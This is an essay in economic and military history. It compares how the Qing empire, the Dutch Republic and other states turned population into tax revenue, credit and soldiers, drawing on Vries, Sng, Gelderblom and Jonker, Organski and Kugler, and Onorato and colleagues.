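The Qing dynasty ruled about 400 million people when it went to war with Britain in 1839, while the United Kingdom had about 26 million. Britain won within three years and never had more than about 12,000 soldiers in China. Enough tax and army records survive to trace roughly how such a large population produced so little military force.

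### The two wars

The first war began over opium, which British merchants bought in India and smuggled into China. Silver flowed out of China to pay for it. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium near Canton (Guangzhou). Britain responded by sending a fleet and about 4,000 soldiers, who reached the Chinese coast in June 1840. Reinforcements from India brought the army to some 12,000 by the summer of 1842, in addition to several thousand sailors and marines. Accounts of the war give very different British totals, mostly because they use figures from different dates or include the ships' crews.

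The British fleet moved along the coast faster than Chinese troops could march. It occupied the island of Zhoushan, threatened the approaches to Beijing, took the forts below Canton, and then went north to capture Xiamen and Ningbo. A commander in Shanghai who asked the emperor for orders waited about twenty days for a reply, because an urgent dispatch took ten days to reach Beijing. British commanders were months away from London but chose their own targets.

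Steamships helped most on the rivers, where they could tow sailing warships against the current. In July 1842 the fleet went up the Yangzi to Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. About 7,000 British and Indian soldiers stormed the city, outnumbering its garrison of a few thousand in the battle that decided the war. Having blocked the canal, the fleet went on to threaten Nanjing, and the court gave in. Under the Treaty of Nanjing, China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

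In the Second Opium War (1856–1860), Britain and France took Canton and forced a new treaty on China in 1858. The next year, a British attack on the Dagu forts, which guarded the river route to Beijing, failed with more than 400 casualties. In 1860 some 18,000 British, Indian and French troops landed farther along the coast, took the forts from the landward side, marched on Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The Qing were also fighting the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), which devastated the southern half of the country and nearly overthrew them. The peace terms with Britain and France opened more ports, admitted foreign diplomats to Beijing and gave Britain Kowloon, on the mainland opposite Hong Kong.

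### Output and subsistence

Vries (2012), in *Public Finance in China and Britain in the Long Eighteenth Century*, uses an estimate of about 4 billion taels for Chinese output in 1833 (a tael was about 37 grams of silver), but warns that it is little better than a guess. That comes to 10 taels a head. Sng (2011), in *Size and Dynastic Decline*, puts the cost of food and clothing for one person at about 6.8 taels in 1800. On these figures, the average person in China produced about one and a half times what it took to stay alive.

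Vries's figures for the national debt imply a British national income of around £300 million in 1821. This is about £14 a head if divided among the 21 million people of Britain and Ireland, or £21 if divided among the people of Britain alone. Measured in silver, the British produced four to six times as much per head as the Chinese. But silver bought about three times as much in China, so a tael went about as far there as a pound did in Britain. Measured by what it could buy at home, British output per head was only 1.4 to 2.1 times China's, or two to three times subsistence. The gap must have widened by 1839, as British industry grew.

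Poverty therefore accounts for only part of China's weakness. After subsistence, China would still have had about 1.3 billion taels left, compared with the equivalent of 160 million for Britain and Ireland. But this result depends heavily on the cost of subsistence. If it was 9.5 taels instead of 6.8, China's surplus drops to 200 million taels, only about twice what the British surplus would be at the same cost. Chinese peasants may have lived that close to the margin, but on the available figures China lost much more of its advantage at the next step, taxation.

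### How much the two governments collected

China's official central taxes came to 42 million taels in 1849, about the same as half a century earlier. On the eve of the war, Qing tax revenue was at most 2 percent of national income, while the Tokugawa shogunate in Japan collected more than 15 percent. British taxes may have exceeded 20 percent of GDP during the Napoleonic Wars and were still above 10 percent in 1850.

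The table shows China's advantage over Britain and Ireland at each step from population to revenue. Money is in taels for China and pounds for Britain and Ireland, and one tael is counted as one pound because each bought about the same amount at home. The money figures come from different years between 1821 and 1849.

| | China | Britain and Ireland | China's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 million | 21 million | 19 to 1 |
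| Output | 4 billion | 300 million | 13 to 1 |
| Output above subsistence | 1.3 billion | 160 million | 8 to 1 |
| Central tax revenue | 42 million | 50–60 million | about 3 to 4 |

Besides official taxes, the Qing government collected surcharges and sold offices and titles, and the emperor's household had its own revenues. Vries puts the total at no more than 300 million taels, which he calls a very high guess. That would be five times British revenue but only 7.5 percent of Chinese output, a smaller share than Britain took of its output. Only a minor part of the total reached Beijing.

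Beckley's figures for the two countries seem to contradict each other. He gives China a defence budget more than twice Britain's, but tax revenue only a fifth as large. This is probably partly because the two comparisons use different units. In silver, China's official taxes were worth about £14 million, roughly a quarter of British revenue and close to Beckley's fifth. For military spending, Vries compares purchasing power and finds that China spent about 1.8 times as much as Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s. In silver, Britain spent about 1.7 times as much as China over the same period. Britain cut its forces after 1815, so China's lead in purchasing power could well have passed two to one by 1839.

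In most years between 1816 and 1850, Britain spent more than half of its budget on interest on debts from earlier wars. The Qing had no debt, and in 1766 they spent 61 percent of their silver budget on the military. China could therefore spend more on defence than Britain even if it collected somewhat less. But British military spending per person was more than ten times as high.

### Why a large realm may collect less

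In 1713 the Kangxi emperor promised to keep the head tax at its 1712 quotas forever. His successor merged it into the land tax, which was a fixed sum of silver for each plot. The government's land records were based on a survey of 1578–1582, and most of the land that farmers cleared after the dynasty's first century was never added to them. Growth in population and farmland therefore brought in little extra tax, and rising prices reduced the value of the revenue. By Sng's estimate, Qing revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population in 1685, 5.4 percent in 1753 and 2.3 percent in 1848. While the population nearly tripled over that period, the number of people the revenue could support fell from roughly 14 million to about 9 million.

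Sng argues that China's size made low taxes hard to avoid. In his model, the emperor sets a tax rate, and officials in each county collect the tax and extort something extra. The peasants revolt if the two together take more than a certain share of their output. An official who is caught extorting loses a fixed amount, but the emperor can't watch everyone, and he watches distant officials least. A revolt would hurt the emperor far more than it would hurt an official on a short posting, so the emperor has to set the tax low enough to leave room for the extortion he expects.

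A simplified version shows how this works. Let Y be a county's output, r the share at which peasants revolt, and e the share that the official extorts. Suppose his risk of being caught rises with the square of e. He gains most by extorting e = Y/K, where K is higher the more closely the emperor watches and the more harshly he punishes. The emperor can then tax only r − e, so his revenue from the county is

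(r − Y/K) × Y.

The table uses invented numbers, with r at 30 percent.

| County output | Revenue if closely watched (K = 4,000) | Revenue if loosely watched (K = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.5 | 20 |
| 150 | 39.4 | 22.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 20 |

The peasants pay 30 percent in every case. As output grows, each official has more to steal while the penalty stays the same, so officials extort a growing share. In the loosely watched county, revenue stops rising when output reaches 150, and by 200 it has fallen back to its starting level. Population growth can therefore leave a large state's government poorer, even though the people are no poorer and pay no less.

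Harsher punishment would not necessarily have solved the problem. The emperor's information was unreliable, so Sng reasons that severe penalties would also have fallen on honest officials and driven them out of the service. The Qing also added few officials. The number of counties stayed at about 1,500, while the average county's population grew from just over 100,000 in 1700 to nearly 300,000 in 1850.

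Some evidence suggests that extortion was as important as the model requires. Sng cites a calculation that the average county magistrate took 30,000 taels a year beyond his official pay, which was at most about 2,300. Across all counties this comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury. The estimate is rough, but other sources describe the same practice. In the early nineteenth century, tax collectors often credited a peasant with only half or 60 percent of the grain he handed over, while powerful families paid the proper amount or nothing.

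Sng also finds that in 1820, prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per head and had fewer counties for their area, even after allowing for population density. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, capitals under earlier dynasties, had no clear effect on the number of counties, which makes it less likely that the Qing had simply inherited the pattern.

Revenue probably did not fall only because the quotas were fixed in silver while prices rose. When prices fell in the early nineteenth century and the same quotas became a heavier burden, the court waived part of the land tax, including about 14 percent of it in 1812 and again in 1848. It seems to have believed that the peasants could not bear more.

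Japan's rulers also believed in the Confucian duty to tax lightly and enjoyed a long peace, so neither the belief nor the peace can fully explain why China taxed so much less. China's core provinces were almost ninety times the size of the shogun's own lands, which fits Sng's argument. But Japanese villages were jointly responsible for their taxes, which gave officials fewer chances to cheat individual households. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of size and joint responsibility.

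### An army spread out to keep order

On paper the Qing had about 800,000 troops, or 0.2 percent of the population. Some 200,000 belonged to the Banners, the hereditary forces of the Manchu conquerors, which guarded Beijing and other strategic places. The other 600,000 served in the Green Standard Army, mostly in small posts across the provinces, where they guarded roads and granaries and hunted bandits and smugglers. Vries notes that real strength was much lower, because the rolls included many men who were not really soldiers.

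Moving these troops to the coast left other districts without a police force, and by 1839 there were already few to spare. Guangdong province, where the war began, had one Green Standard soldier for every 96 people in the 1760s, but only one for every 312 around 1820, because its garrison had shrunk slightly while its population had tripled. Rebellions became more frequent from the 1770s, which increased the need for policing even as the government became less able to pay for it.

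Most of the military budget probably went to keeping the soldiers and their families alive. The regular budget of about 30 million taels came to 37 or 38 taels for each of the 800,000 men, enough to feed and clothe five or six people at 1800 prices. That would have left little for new weapons or training.

The court was also reluctant to pay for a long war. The defence against Britain cost about 30 million taels, less than one year's official taxes. After the first round of fighting, but before the two sides had agreed on peace, the Daoguang emperor ordered coastal troops to start demobilizing to save money. China had enough men to replace its losses many times over, but the emperor had no ready way to pay for them because the Qing never borrowed as the British did.

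### Guns and ships

Most Chinese soldiers with firearms carried matchlocks, which used a burning cord to light the powder. Many British and Indian soldiers still had flintlocks. Both weapons failed in the wet, but some British and Indian units had percussion muskets, which used a small explosive cap and could fire in the rain. Outside Canton in May 1841, armed villagers surrounded a company of Indian soldiers whose flintlocks would not fire in a storm. Marines with percussion muskets rescued them.

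Artillery and ships made a larger difference. Many Chinese forts had heavy guns in fixed mountings that could not turn to follow a moving ship, and their walls often gave little protection against troops who landed out of range and attacked from behind. China also had no navy able to fight the British at sea, so the British could choose where to fight, bring most of their army there, and leave before reinforcements arrived.

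### India's part in the British victory

Comparing China's 400 million people with Britain's 26 million leaves out India. The East India Company, a British trading company that had become a government, ruled roughly 100 million people there by 1839. Counting them on the British side reduces China's advantage from about 15 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The Company's army had 230,000 men by 1820, few of them British, and Indian taxpayers paid for it. Indian soldiers made up a large part of the force that went to China, and the Company owned the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could operate in very shallow water and did much of the fighting around Canton.

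Counting India's population on Britain's side makes the British victory less surprising, but that side still had far fewer people than China. Much of India's population was also unavailable for war elsewhere, for the same reason as China's. Most of the East India Company's army had to stay in India to keep the Company in power, and part of it was fighting in Afghanistan between 1839 and 1842.

### Other explanations of the defeat

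Vries puts more weight on institutions than Sng does. Britain and China each had between 20,000 and 30,000 civil officials, although China had about twenty times as many people. Most of Britain's officials were tax collectors, and in 1787 collecting the excise (taxes on goods such as beer) cost only 5 percent of the proceeds. Collecting China's land tax cost between a fifth and a quarter of the proceeds, not counting illegal fees. Wealthy Britons sat in Parliament and lent to a government they helped to control, while the Chinese gentry had no such stake in theirs. Vries thinks the Qing kept taxes low partly by choice, because they had no dangerous neighbours after the 1760s and because the Manchus, a small foreign elite, feared provoking the peasants. He also doubts that any government could have run a country of China's size centrally before modern transport, which is fairly close to Sng's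 view.

Other historians emphasize British coal and industry, which mattered on the Yangzi because sailing ships alone would have struggled to bring an army to the Grand Canal. But Britain raised large forces before steam power had much effect on war. At the height of the Napoleonic Wars it had about 400,000 men in its regular army and navy, including foreign troops, from a home population of about 17.5 million, counting Ireland. British industry also does not explain why China had so few troops to defend the canal.

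*The Gunpowder Age* (2016), by the historian Tonio Andrade, argues that Chinese armies kept up with European ones while they fought often, and fell behind during the long peace after the mid-eighteenth century, when Europeans were improving their artillery and drill in frequent wars. The successful defence of the Dagu forts in 1859 supports this argument, because it suggests that Chinese forces could improve within a few years once they had a reason to. This explanation is compatible with the fiscal one, since a long peace also gave the Qing little reason to raise taxes for better weapons.

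The Qing court neglected its coastal defences more for lack of money than out of ignorance. Sng shows that it had known for decades that it was weak at sea. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told the coastal provinces to strengthen their defences against Britain, and in 1834 the Daoguang emperor complained that his forts could not stop two British warships from sailing up the Pearl River. The court did misjudge the British, and its ignorance may explain why it risked a war in 1839. Lin Zexu told the emperor that their tight leg wrappings would make them helpless on land. During the war the emperor relied for news on officials he could not check, as he did for taxes, and the commander at Canton reported the humiliating settlement of 1841 as a success.

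The period after 1850 is the best test of whether China's population could have yielded more revenue. The Taiping Rebellion forced the court to let provincial governors raise their own taxes and armies, and official revenue grew from 42 million taels in 1849 to 300 million in 1911. Rising prices and new taxes on trade account for some of this increase, but the increase also fits Sng's argument that a governor can watch his officials more closely than a distant emperor can. It also shows that China's size did not make low revenue unavoidable, since the country was still enormous. But the governors now controlled much of the money and did not always spend it on a common defence. When China went to war with Japan in 1894, only Manchuria and Zhili, the province around Beijing, mobilized.

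## Taxes, credit and hired soldiers: the Dutch Republic against Spain and France

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2017) puts Qing revenue per head in the early eighteenth century at just over two days' earnings of an unskilled town worker. By the end of that century the Dutch Republic was collecting more than twenty days' earnings per head, the most of the twelve European states that Karaman and Pamuk compared in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (2013). Heavy taxes, and the loans they supported, let the Republic pay for large fleets and armies for more than a century despite its very small population.

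The Republic was a league of seven provinces that broke away from the king of Spain. It had about 1.5 million people in 1600 and just under 2 million from 1650 on, while Spain had about 8 million and France about 20 million. The Spanish king also ruled about 7 million people in Italy and the southern Netherlands, another million in Portugal between 1580 and 1640, and millions more in the Americas. Spain had about five times as many people as the Republic, or about ten times as many counting the king's other European subjects.

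### How Holland taxed and borrowed

Holland, the largest and richest province, paid more than half of the Republic's common war budget. Before the revolt, its towns collected their own excises on beer, grain, peat and other everyday goods. In 1574 the provincial assembly, the Estates, was desperate for money, so it took over these taxes and made them uniform. The provinces that formed the Union of Utrecht in 1579 agreed to adopt a similar system. Unlike the fixed Qing land tax, the excises brought in more as trade and population grew. Gelderblom and Jonker (2011), in *Public Finance and Economic Growth*, report that Holland's revenue doubled between 1590 and 1609.

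The province borrowed by selling annuities and bills. A life annuity paid the buyer until death, and a redeemable annuity paid until the province chose to return the money. Bills ran for up to a year, after which the holder could ask for repayment, but few did. In 1640 the Estates thought 800,000 guilders would cover any repayments lenders might demand on a debt of 94 million.

Lenders had good reason to trust the province. Eighteen towns had seats in the Estates, and many of the men who governed those towns had lent the province money. They voted for the taxes that paid their interest, and they would have lost money in a default. The Spanish king's bankers, by contrast, had no vote on his taxes or his wars.

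Even so, Holland often had to force people to lend. Between 1599 and 1603, about half of the 6.5 million guilders it borrowed came from compulsory loans. Officials assessed the wealth of every household, and anyone with 2,000 guilders or more had to lend half a percent of their wealth. The rich were reluctant to lend because trade paid better, and the fortunes of Amsterdam merchants may have been growing by as much as 12.5 percent a year.

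The table shows Holland's debt from when its credit first recovered to the end of its wars with Louis XIV. The last column gives the approximate share of tax revenue that went to lenders, calculated by multiplying the interest rate by the ratio of debt to yearly tax revenue.

| | Interest rate | Debt (million guilders) | Debt as a multiple of yearly taxes | Share of taxes needed for interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
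| About 1590 | 12% | 1.5 | not given | not given |
| 1609 | 6.25% | 14.4 | 3 | 19% |
| About 1650 | 5% | 125.5 | 12 | 60% |
| 1690 | 4% | 160 | 8.5 | 34% |
| 1713 | 4% | almost 300 | 14 | 56% |

The figures for 1690 and 1713 are somewhat too high, because a withholding tax took back part of the interest. At a rate of 10 percent, the annual interest on the 1713 debt would have exceeded Holland's entire tax revenue.

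The 1650 figures also give a rough idea of Holland's tax burden in silver. If interest of 7 million guilders took 60 percent of revenue, Holland was collecting about 11.7 million guilders a year from roughly 800,000 people. A guilder held about 10 grams of silver, so the burden was some 145 grams per head, compared with about 4 grams in official Qing taxes in 1849. For the Republic as a whole, Karaman and Pamuk find that revenue per head in silver more than doubled over the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

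### What a low interest rate is worth

Suppose a government can set aside 1 million guilders of tax revenue a year to pay interest. It can borrow 25 million guilders at 4 percent, but only 10 million at 10 percent. If a soldier costs 200 guilders a year, an illustrative figure, the larger loan would pay for an army of 25,000 through a five-year war and the smaller one for an army of 10,000.

| | No borrowing | Borrowing at 10% | Borrowing at 4% |
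|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, if the debt is never repaid | 5,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Soldiers, if the debt is repaid over 20 years | 5,000 | 8,500 | 13,600 |

A low interest rate helps a government most when it never has to repay the principal. For the same annual payment, a government borrowing at 4 percent can hire 2.5 times as many soldiers as one borrowing at 10 percent if both pay only interest, but only 1.6 times as many if both must repay the loan over 20 years.

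More generally, a state that pledges a share k of its revenue to lenders can borrow

k × P × t / i,

where P is its population, t the tax per head and i the interest rate. A state with a fifth of its rival's population can therefore borrow as much as its rival if it taxes each person twice as heavily and pays 4 percent instead of 10. But it pays for the larger army long after the war. Unless it repays the debt, it can't use the same tax revenue to borrow for the next war.

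### Low rates came late

In 1608 the province of Holland lowered its borrowing rate to 6.25 percent, which was still more than Castile, the core of the Spanish monarchy, or France paid. It did not borrow at 4 percent until 1655, seven years after Spain recognized Dutch independence. Cheap long-term credit therefore cannot explain why Spain agreed to a truce in 1609.

Spain had trouble with short-term credit. Its armies in the Netherlands depended on bankers, many of them Genoese, who advanced cash against future taxes and American silver. Silver and gold from the colonies never supplied more than about a quarter of the treasury's revenue. When the crown owed more than it could pay, it stopped paying the bankers and made them accept long-term annuities instead. It did this in 1575, 1596, 1607, 1627 and 1647, all during its war with the Dutch. So a king could have a low rate on his annuities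 and still be unable to pay an army that month. In November 1576, unpaid Spanish troops sacked Antwerp, and within days several provinces that had stayed loyal to the king joined the rebels in trying to expel his soldiers.

The Dutch paid for their own war mostly out of taxes. After almost four decades of fighting, Holland's debt in 1609 was no more than three years' revenue. Holland borrowed much more heavily between 1621 and 1648, but Gelderblom and Jonker estimate that its debt grew by about as much as it paid in interest, so investors were in effect lending their interest back. Over those years, its spending on the war and other needs therefore roughly equaled its tax revenue. Credit spared the province from using those taxes for interest and let it spend more than it collected in a bad year.

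Dutch interest rates then fell because the economy slowed after about 1650 and families with large savings found fewer profitable uses for them in trade. The fall had little to do with good government. Gelderblom and Jonker conclude that a large, cheap debt required both trustworthy institutions and people with money to lend. A small country could therefore use credit in place of people only if it was rich.

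### Buying soldiers abroad

Before mass conscription, a government with money could recruit well beyond its borders. English, Scottish, French and German companies made up much of the Dutch army around 1600, and many of the sailors on Dutch ships came from Norway and the German coast. Hiring foreigners let the Republic enlarge its forces without taking workers from the farms and workshops that paid its taxes.

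Because Dutch wages were high, foreign soldiers were cheaper for the Republic to hire than Dutch ones. If a tax raises twenty days' pay per head at home, and wages in a German state are half as high in silver, the same tax buys forty days' work there. Karaman and Pamuk, in an article on Ottoman finance, caution that revenue measured in silver overstates the strength of north-western Europe, where prices were higher. This is less of a problem for soldiers the Republic recruited in cheaper countries.

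Both the Dutch and Spanish armies recruited in many countries, and foreign soldiers had little reason to stay if their pay stopped. Spain's Army of Flanders mutinied repeatedly over arrears, sometimes while a campaign was going well. Dutch pay could also be late, but private financiers often advanced it to the captains because they expected the provinces to repay them.

### Water and allies

The Dutch survived the most dangerous years of the revolt with hardly any credit. Holland suspended interest payments in 1572 and borrowed from army commanders and suppliers at very high rates. In 1574 the rebels broke the dykes and sailed a fleet across the flooded fields to end the Spanish siege of Leiden. Towns in Flanders and Brabant had also sold annuities for generations, but Spain reconquered most of both provinces by 1585. These provinces had less protection from water than Holland and Zeeland,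 which suggests that finance alone would not have saved the revolt.

Holland put its finances in order only after 1588, when the Spanish Armada failed and the Spanish army's advance stalled. Spain spent much of the next decade fighting England and intervening in a French civil war, which allowed Dutch trade and revenue to grow. The Republic therefore had good credit partly because it had survived, although that credit later helped it survive again.

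Under the truce of 1609, the Dutch had twelve years of peace, and Spain treated them as if they were independent. Spain had defaulted again in 1607, so the result fits the view that the Dutch could outlast it financially. The final settlement of 1648 owed more to allies. France had been at war with Spain since 1635, and Catalonia and Portugal had both revolted in 1640. If the French are counted, the Dutch side had about 22 million people, more than the king of Spain ruled in Europe.

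In 1672, France, England and two German princes attacked the Republic. More than 100,000 French troops overran the eastern provinces and took Utrecht within weeks. The Dutch then flooded a belt of land in front of Holland. The French tried to cross it on the ice in December, but a thaw forced them back. The Dutch fleet prevented an English and French landing.

Holland's credit collapsed during the invasion. Its bills fell to 30 percent of their face value, and so many holders demanded repayment that the Estates suspended it. Officials accepted silver objects in place of cash. The province kept going by forcing people to lend, raising almost 25 million guilders in forced loans between 1672 and 1675, compared with 10 million in voluntary ones. Its registers of household wealth mattered more than investors' confidence, though without a century of commercial success people would have had little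 to lend.

The Republic also used its money to find and keep allies, paying subsidies to princes who could not otherwise afford to fight. Austria, Spain and Brandenburg fought France during the war, England made peace in 1674, and by the end of that year the French had left almost all Dutch territory. Finance and alliances seem to have been the main reasons they left, although flooding probably did most to stop their advance in the summer of 1672.

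The Dutch could mount an invasion as well as flood their fields in defence. In 1688 William of Orange, who commanded the Dutch forces, crossed the Channel to England with about 15,000 regular soldiers and several hundred ships. The Republic hired about 14,000 troops from German princes to replace them at home. This allowed a country of 2 million people to invade a neighbour without leaving its own frontier unguarded. The success still depended on luck and politics, because Louis XIV attacked the Rhineland instead of the Netherlands, and many English officers deserted King James II. England then joined the Dutch in war against France.

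### How the lead wore away

Twenty-five years of almost continuous war followed. By the end, Holland had to offer lenders lotteries and tax exemptions, and in 1709 it borrowed from the Swiss canton of Bern. The provinces' common treasury suspended payments in 1715. Holland's towns, which had once supported ambitious wars, now wanted to stay out of them.

The next table gives army and navy sizes, in thousands, from Karaman and Pamuk. They do not state a unit for the naval figures, so these are useful only for comparing fleets with one another.

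| | Army, 1700 | Army, 1780 | Navy, 1700 | Navy, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 90 | 27 | 86 | 22 |
| Spain | 37 | 64 | 26 | 62 |
| France | 224 | 183 | 118 | 85 |
| England | 76 | 79 | 115 | 109 |

In 1700 France had about eleven times as many people as the Republic but only 2.5 times as many soldiers. By 1780 it had about thirteen times as many people and almost seven times as many soldiers, so the ratio of soldiers was much closer to the ratio of people. Over the same period, Austria's army grew from 62,000 to 253,000, Prussia's from 37,000 to 181,000 and Russia's from 52,000 to 408,000.

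Dutch tax revenue per head was still the highest in Europe in the 1780s, but old debts absorbed much of it, and other states had narrowed the gap. France, Spain, England, Austria and Prussia by then collected between ten and twenty days' wages per head. If France took at least ten days' wages and the Dutch a little over twenty, French revenue could buy at least six times as much labour in France as Dutch revenue could in the Republic. Britain defeated the Republic in a war that ended in 1784, and a Prussian army overran it in a few weeks in 1787. In 1795, when the rivers froze hard, French troops crossed the water defences and conquered it.

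The larger states did not simply copy Dutch finance. Gelderblom and Jonker argue that it depended on local officials who knew their lenders, and that the "Dutch finance" William brought to England did not work well there. England had instead centralized its taxes after 1660, until about 90 percent of gross revenue reached the treasury. Austria and Prussia caught up under rulers who did not share power with commercial towns. Karaman and Pamuk find that war raised revenue most in urban states with representative government and in rural states with authoritarian government. A populous rival could erode the Dutch lead without Dutch institutions, as long as it found some way to collect comparable revenue.

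A state that lacked savings of its own could borrow abroad. In the eighteenth century, Amsterdam investors lent to Denmark, Austria and Russia because they could earn more there than at home. A poor country with a reliable government could therefore increase its power by borrowing from a richer one, as Japan later did to fight Russia.

The Dutch lead lasted more than a century, much longer than a lead in weapons normally would, because tax systems and lenders' trust take a long time to build. Once other states caught up, population mattered more, though a larger population still did not always mean more power. In 1700 England had less than three times the Republic's population and about a quarter of France's, but it replaced the Dutch as the leading naval power. France was slower to turn its large population into revenue, since only about 40 percent of the taxes its people paid reached the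 central treasury.

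## What share of its people a state can mobilize

Tax revenue per head is an unfair measure of a government's capacity to extract revenue, because some economies are much easier to tax than others. Customs officers can collect from every ship that enters a port, and an oil company can pay its royalties in a single transfer, but a peasant who eats his own harvest leaves no transaction to tax. A fair measure compares what a government collects with what a typical government would collect from the same economy.

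### Tax effort as a measure of political capacity

Organski and Kugler made this comparison in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars* (1977) to explain why poor states had beaten richer ones. They presented the same approach in "Davids and Goliaths", a chapter of *The War Ledger* (1980).

Their method came from economists who study taxation. A regression, which finds the formula that best fits data from many countries, predicts each country's tax revenue as a share of output from the size of its export, mining and farming sectors. Exports and mining make taxes easier to collect, while farming makes them harder. Dividing the actual share by the predicted one gives the country's tax effort. A score of 1 is normal for an economy of that kind, and a score of 2 means the government collects twice the predicted amount.

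Organski and Kugler then used tax effort to adjust gross national product (GNP):

power = GNP × (tax effort)^1.75 + foreign aid × tax effort of the recipient

They raised tax effort to the power of 1.75 because a government has to collect resources and then deliver them where it wants them. They had no measure of delivery, so they assumed that a government good at collecting would also be good at delivering. Counting both tasks equally would have meant squaring tax effort, but they thought delivery was somewhat easier and chose a lower exponent.

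The choice of exponent can decide which country ranks higher. Suppose country A has a GNP of $30 billion and collects 12 percent of it in taxes, while country B has a GNP of $10 billion and collects 30 percent. If the regression predicts 15 percent for both, their tax efforts are 0.8 and 2. A then scores about 20 and B about 34, so B appears stronger with a third of the output. With an exponent of 1, A would score 24 and B 20.

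### Results in four conflicts

Organski and Kugler chose conflicts in which both sides risked losing territory and so had reason to fight as hard as they could. They also preferred cases in which the usual measures gave the wrong forecast.

| Conflict | Stronger side by GNP | Stronger side by the new measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and Arab states, 1967 | Arab states | about equal | Israel won in six days |
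| Israel and Arab states, 1973 | Arab states | Israel, by a wide margin | Israel won after early setbacks |
| Vietnam before large-scale American intervention | South | North | North was gaining |
| Vietnam at the height of American intervention | South | about equal | stalemate |
| Korea, 1950 | South | South | North overran most of the South |
| Korea, 1951–1952 | South | South, by 1.2 or 1.3 to 1 | stalemate |
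| China and India, 1962 | China, by 2 or 3 to 1 | China, by 10 to 50 to 1 | China won |

The new measure fits the results much better than GNP does, although it still does not account for North Korea's initial success. It also gives Israel a larger advantage in 1973 than in 1967, even though Israel won faster in 1967. Organski and Kugler had expected the reverse, and suggest that Israel's surprise air attack explains the speed of the 1967 victory. That is plausible, but they had hypothesized that equal sides would fight to a draw.

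These results are weak evidence that the measure would forecast other wars. Organski and Kugler knew who had won when they chose the conflicts and the exponent. They also concentrated on wars where forecasts based on GNP were wrong, so they learned little about how often their correction would make a correct forecast wrong.

The Vietnam result depends heavily on how Organski and Kugler counted foreign help. They multiplied American support for South Vietnam, including what the United States spent on its own operations there, by South Vietnam's low tax effort. An American division therefore counted for less because the government in Saigon was bad at collecting taxes. They reasoned that the Americans had to operate in a country Saigon ran, but the size of the reduction is hard to justify. They acknowledge that by ordinary accounting the North's resources were tiny compared with those of the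 South and its ally.

High taxes may also result from war rather than cause success in it. North Vietnam raised more resources as the American commitment grew, and Israel had been preparing for war since its foundation. A threat may lead people both to accept heavy taxes and to fight stubbornly, even if the taxes contribute little to victory. War can't be the whole explanation, because South Vietnam was also fighting for survival and still collected less than its economy should have yielded. Tax effort measured several years before each war would be a better test.

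A low score is ambiguous too, since a government may collect little by choice or because it can't collect more. Organski and Kugler therefore restricted the measure to developing countries, where they assumed governments took all they could, and made an exception for Israel. Fisunoglu and colleagues, who include Kugler, later replaced it for comparisons between rich and poor countries. Their index estimates the most that any government could collect from a given economy, measures how close the actual government comes to that amount, and combines the result with life expectancy. They take the index's correlation of only 0.43 with income per head as evidence that poor states can mobilize their people as well as rich ones. The First World War gives reason to doubt this.

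### Soldiers as a share of the population

Governments take people as well as money. The table shows the share of the population mobilized at a single date. It counts men in uniform at home and at the front, and excludes colonial troops where possible.

| State and year | Under arms | Population | Mobilized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1780 | 181,000 | about 5.5 million | 3.3% |
| France, 1794 | 732,000 | about 27 million | 2.7% |
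| Russia, early 1917 | about 9 million | about 170 million | 5% |
| Britain, 1917 | about 4.2 million | about 46 million | 9% |
| Germany, 1917 | about 7 million | about 67 million | 10% |
| France, 1918 | 5.3 million | about 33 million | 16% |

The size of Prussia's army comes from Karaman and Pamuk, and the French figures come from Onorato and colleagues. The growth rates that Onorato and colleagues give for the British army and navy also imply a British total close to the one shown. The German and Russian figures are round estimates and could easily be off by a tenth. The French share for 1918 is probably too high, because the population figure used to calculate it seems to leave out districts under German occupation. With France's prewar population of nearly 40 million, the share would be about 13 percent.

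The Prussian figure of 3.3 percent is more remarkable than the French one for 1794 because it is for peacetime. Prussia reached it partly by hiring foreigners, who made up a large part of the army, and partly by sending its own peasant soldiers home to their farms for most of the year. The army therefore took much less labour out of the economy than the figure suggests. The Qing, by comparison, had about 0.2 percent of their people under arms on paper.

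A share measured at one date also leaves out men who have already died, deserted or gone home. Russia called up about 15 million men over the whole war, or 9 percent of its population, and Germany called up about 13 million, or nearly 20 percent.

### The levée en masse

In August 1793, with foreign armies on French soil, the revolutionary government declared a levée en masse, which called on the whole nation to serve. Unmarried men aged 18 to 25 were to go to the front first, while others made weapons, sewed tents or nursed the wounded. Many historians date the mass army from this decree.

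The decree raised the mobilized share, but by less than its reputation suggests. France's army in 1794 was twice as large as at its previous peak in 1747, but the population had also grown, so the share rose by about 60 percent. It then fell to 1.7 percent in 1795 and 1.4 percent in 1797, which was ordinary for the eighteenth century. Napoleon brought it back to 2.7 percent in 1812 with a more traditional draft that let rich men pay substitutes. That figure may be too high, since the Napoleonic figures are paper strengths, according to Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage's *Online Appendix for Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. Across the thirteen great powers in the 2014 version of their study, Onorato and colleagues found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point.

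However, their measure may understate what conscription did for France. Napoleon called up roughly two million Frenchmen between 1800 and 1814, so he could lose an army and raise another within months. An eighteenth-century king who had to recruit and pay volunteers would have struggled to replace an army that quickly, even if his first had been just as large.

### Lists of men

Conscription also avoids a financial problem that the economist Henry Sidgwick described in 1883. If a fifth of a country's workers served in the army at average wages, their pay would equal a fifth of the country's wage bill, and the taxes needed to fund it could badly damage the economy. A draft lets the government pay soldiers less than they could earn elsewhere, which in effect taxes them in labour.

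To draft people fairly, officials need to know who they are and where they live. Earlier governments often told a captain or a town to find a certain number of men, and the recruiters took mostly the poor. In 1733, Prussia instead assigned each regiment a district and had it enrol the boys who lived there. According to HistoryNet, the levée en masse was incomplete and temporary, and mass armies became sustainable because of the bureaucracies of the early nineteenth century, which learned to run schools, railways and postal services.

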